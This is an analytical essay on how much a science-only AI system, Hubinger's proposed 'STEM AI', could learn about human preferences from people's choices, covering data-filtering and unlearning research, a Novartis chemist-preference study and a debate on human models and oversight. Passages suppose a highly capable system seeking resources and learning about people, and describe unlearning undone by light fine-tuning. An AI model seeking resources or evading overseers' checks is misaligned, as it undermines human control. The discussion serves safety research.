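How much a system learns from people's choices depends on what it already knows about them. A system that had read a century of a town's complaints about the rain would learn almost nothing from the town's vote for a covered bridge. A domain-restricted system, which trains on a technical subject without data about people, would start without information about most of what people want, so each choice could teach it more.

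A solver's initial uncertainty about a preference limits how much it can learn about it. If it starts out 99% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question about what people want, it has only 0.08 bits left to learn, however many choices it sees. If it starts out 50% sure, it has 1 bit left to learn.

### A thousand bridges and three solvers

Suppose a thousand towns with the same tastes each choose a footbridge from four AI designs, and a developer trains a new solver on the chosen drawings. Ten yes-or-no questions cover what residents want, including whether they want a roof, a railing, a ramp or a bench. The table gives invented starting points for solvers with three kinds of earlier training.

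| Earlier training | What the solver knows about the ten preferences | Most the bridges can add |
|---|---|---|
| The open web | 99% sure of nine, no idea about the bench | 1.7 bits |
| Engineering textbooks, papers and building codes | 99% sure of five, no idea about the rest | 5.4 bits |
| Physics simulations or formal rules | No idea about any | 10 bits |

The number of bridges isn't the limit. A thousand winners, each chosen from a menu of four, could carry up to 920 bits, which would be enough if the menus varied in all ten respects.

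The web-trained solver would learn mainly about local wishes, like the bench, and about reactions to designs that nobody had written about. The textbook-trained solver would also start with a good deal of information about people, because people wrote its textbooks. A building code that requires railings shows that people don't want to fall, and a limit on sway shows that they dislike feeling a bridge move. But codes set minimum standards, so people's choices among the bridges could still show which of many acceptable designs they like best.

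If a solver trained only on simulations of loads saw a railing about a metre high on every bridge, its physics couldn't explain the railings. It might infer that something of a certain height crosses bridges and must not fall off. The rejected designs probably had railings too, because the system that drew them had learned from human work, so the solver would be learning about people from the proposals, whichever ones the towns chose. The choices would be its main source of information about people only if the designing system had also trained on simulations alone.

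The figure of 10 bits also depends on the solver treating its data as people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assumptions about how people choose. A web-trained solver can learn such assumptions from human writing, which a simulation-trained solver has never seen. The simulation-trained solver might treat a roof as one more building constraint and predict the next bridge correctly without representing anyone's wish to stay dry.

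Human writing would be just as new to this solver. It could understand little of a single letter from a resident, because it had never seen any language. But with enough letters, it could learn the language and then read what residents said they wanted.

### A system confined to science and engineering

Evan Hubinger described a system of this kind, which he called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. The purpose is to keep the AI from modeling humans, and Hubinger refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant for the reasons.

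Confining the system's thoughts might not be enough, because it could build another system that thinks about the outside world. Hubinger suggests that developers could try to stop the system from developing any internal search for ways to achieve goals, or make sure that any such search ignores long-term consequences. He hopes that both would be easier without human models, since a system that models agents may become more like an agent itself.

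STEM AI could be very valuable, for example by solving problems in protein folding and so helping to find cures. But Hubinger notes that it couldn't help researchers align other AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans. It might therefore speed up the development of powerful AI without making that AI safer.

Such a system could train on problems that people wrote or on formal rules alone. According to *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025), current generative models learned mathematics from textbooks, lecture notes, solved exercises and papers, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of its games. The paper also describes a hypothetical "AlphaMath" that would start with only the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference.

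AlphaMath could prove endless true statements, but the axioms wouldn't show which ones people care about. If mathematicians published a thousand of its theorems and ignored the rest, a later version trained on those thousand could begin to learn what people find interesting. Restricting the original version's training data wouldn't prevent this.

### How fully can developers remove a subject?

Developers can remove a narrow subject from training data fairly well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that scored each possible answer separately, and their other abilities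 didn't suffer. When trained further on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, they also resisted learning it far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

However, the filtered models could still answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A system never trained on human writing might likewise be able to use information about people that it received later, such as a folder of adopted designs.

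Filtering whole documents also misses fragments. GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a reason to filter individual tokens. They removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to preserve related knowledge of biology. The largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

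Rathi and Radford also found that an unfiltered model would need about a 7,000th of the computation used for their largest filtered model to predict medical text equally well. When they filtered whole documents instead, it would need about a 30th. Both filtering methods worked better on larger models.

Hiding a single fact from a model can require a lot of deletion. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers tried to keep facts out of a model's Persian training data. Deleting the sentences that stated a fact wasn't enough, so they deleted every mention of its subject, which came to 8.5% of the Persian tokens. Deleting every mention of people would leave little of the web and damage many engineering textbooks.

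A filter can only estimate which text will teach a model about a subject. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering works better if developers also suppress what the model learns about the subject during pretraining. This made the subject substantially harder to learn later.

These experiments mostly removed a technical subject and kept the rest of human writing. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), for example, trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 5.4 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code without scientific content. STEM AI would require keeping the technical subjects and removing the rest.

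*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) comes closer by making a trained model forget everything outside a chosen domain. The researchers also trained a new model on the domain data alone, but it never learned to write coherently and scored almost zero. The first model's forgetting was shallow. After fine-tuning on just 400 general examples, about 40% of attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded. If knowledge of people is equally hard to erase, training on a modest number of adopted texts could bring it back.

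### What 35 chemists' choices added

An experiment at the drug company Novartis shows what choices can add in a technical field. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) showed 35 chemists pairs of molecules and asked which one they would pursue early in drug discovery. The researchers kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer by gut feeling. The molecules came from ChEMBL, a public database, not from an AI, and the researchers recorded both options in each pair.

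The chemists agreed with each other moderately, scoring 0.40 and 0.32 in two trial rounds on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they picked the left and right molecules equally often, two chemists made the same choice about 70% and 66% of the time. Chemists who saw the same pair twice were more consistent with themselves, scoring about 0.6.

Choung and colleagues then collected more than 5,000 choices and trained a small neural network to give each molecule a score. The difference between two molecules' scores determined the predicted chance that a chemist would prefer one to the other, as in the two-option choice rule. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network's accuracy was about 0.6 after 1,000 choices and more than 0.74 after 5,000, and it was still improving. Five thousand choices between two options carry at most 5,000 bits of information,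 less than two pages of English do.

The learned score captured something that standard measures of molecules did not. None of those measures correlated with it above about 0.4, so no single measure accounted for more than about 16% of its variation. The most closely correlated was a formula for how much a molecule resembles a drug. Several measures together might explain more, and some of the remaining variation must be noise. Some molecules that had passed Novartis's rule-based filters also scored poorly. The researchers found four of these unattractive too, for reasons that are hard to write as rules, such as an awkward mix of flexibility and complexity.

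Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, asked language models the same question about 1,000 of the Novartis pairs. The models often predicted chemists' preferences no better than chance, even though they were trained on web text and chemists had published a great deal about molecules. The best of them beat human chemists on the benchmark's other questions.

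This failure resembles that of Bao and colleagues' AI judges but may have a different cause. Mirza and colleagues gave the models each molecule as a line of text, and the models also did poorly on other questions about molecular structure. They may have learned what chemists like in general but failed to identify it in these molecules. The models also date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger.

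The Novartis score reveals the chemists' professional taste, such as their dislike of long flexible chains and their liking for certain nitrogen-containing rings. It doesn't show which diseases they hoped to cure or whether they cared about the price of medicines. Even their taste is partly technical judgment, since a chemist may reject a molecule because it looks hard to make or likely to be toxic.

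The score is also reliable only for fairly ordinary molecules. When the researchers used a generator to push the score far beyond its values in the training data, some of the molecules it produced were odd or chemically invalid. A solver trained on simulations and given the same 5,000 choices could learn which molecules to propose next. It might also infer something about human bodies, because the chemists had to imagine a drug that people could swallow, but it would learn hardly anything about what people want outside the laboratory.

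### How many bits does a useful system need?

Shah replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that a system with so little information about people would be much less useful. An AI system could do a vast range of things, and each bit of information about what people want halves that range. Picking one design out of a million sound bridges, for example, takes about 20 bits. Shah argued that the most useful systems will be the ones that get the most bits and interpret them correctly. Any system with a good idea of what people want must understand people well, so it has the human model that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid.

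A general rule such as "change as little as possible" supplies only a few bits of information. Shah was more hopeful about learning from the state of the world, as in the experiment with the unbroken vase, because it supplies more. He thought developers could accept a less useful system only if the whole world agreed not to build more useful ones or if one developer was far ahead of the rest.

Garrabrant cared more about distance from human models, because he thought it would help overseers. If a system has no reason to think about people, overseers can treat any sign that it is doing so as a warning. But he accepted that a system that couldn't learn reasoning from people would have to discover it through something like evolution, and that the result might be hard to understand.

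Shah agreed that these were different kinds of risk. He thought that a system without human models could be fairly safe if it was only somewhat smarter than people. But he thought a far more capable one might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about people, and it could learn quickly. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on such systems forever, since human values would have to be included eventually.

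They came closer to agreeing about feedback. Shah accepted that judging how a system reasons gives it more information about people than judging only its results. He guessed that this might multiply the information about people by ten for a system that does physics, but add only 1% for one that does marketing, because the marketing task already contains a lot of information about people.

When engineers adopt a domain-restricted system's design without comment, they give feedback only on the result. Silent adoption is therefore one of the less revealing ways to guide the system, and it gives them little control over the system's reasoning.

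The strength of Shah's argument depends on the task. He gave DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that does excellent science without modelling people. AlphaFold didn't need bits about preferences because a protein's shape doesn't depend on what anybody wants. A good footbridge does depend on preferences, but 20 bits about bridges are far from a general understanding of people. A system could have enough of those bits to design a good bridge and still not know nearly everything else that Garrabrant worried about.

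### What changes how much leaks

The following is reasoning from the limits on what a choice can carry, and no experiment here has tested it. It assumes that the designing system itself knows nothing about people, so that choices are the only leak. A choice from K options reveals at most log₂ K bits, and less if the solver sees only the winner. For a thousand adopted designs, the limits are:

| Options on each menu | If the solver sees only the winners | If it also sees the rejected designs |
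|---|---|---|
| 2 | 280 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 4 | 920 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 1,024 | 8,600 bits | 10,000 bits |

Each choice from a smaller menu reveals less about the person choosing, but the total doesn't fall much if people keep choosing until they get the bridge they want. Narrowing a million designs down to one takes at least 20 choices between two options or two choices among 1,024, and either route conveys about 20 bits. A user who regenerates a menu five times before accepting a design has in effect chosen from the designs on all six menus.

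Deleting the rejected designs hides the most information when menus are small. With two options, it hides at least 72% of what the choices could have revealed, but with 1,024 it may hide only about 14%. The rejected designs on a huge menu look much like the system's usual output, so they add little for a solver that already has the proposal distribution. Deleting them can also lead a solver without that distribution to infer the wrong preference.

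Written comments can leak far more information than choices. A 100-character note about why an engineer rejected a design carries about 100 bits, while a choice from four options carries at most two. Even if most of the note's bits concern language, a developer who wants to keep information about people out of a system should worry more about comments than choices.

Retraining on adopted designs builds people's tastes into the system. After two rounds in the town that prefers arches, arches made up 90% of the output. Two designs picked at random were then of different types only 18% of the time, down from 50% at the start, so later choices between two designs revealed less about this preference. But by then even the designs that nobody chose leaned strongly towards arches, so deleting the records of choices couldn't hide the preference.

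A developer could avoid this by using an automated test of strength and sway to select the training designs. The selection would then reveal what the test measures, including whatever its writers decided people should tolerate, but nothing more about residents' tastes. Residents could still vote on which bridge to build, as long as the developer kept the results out of the training data.
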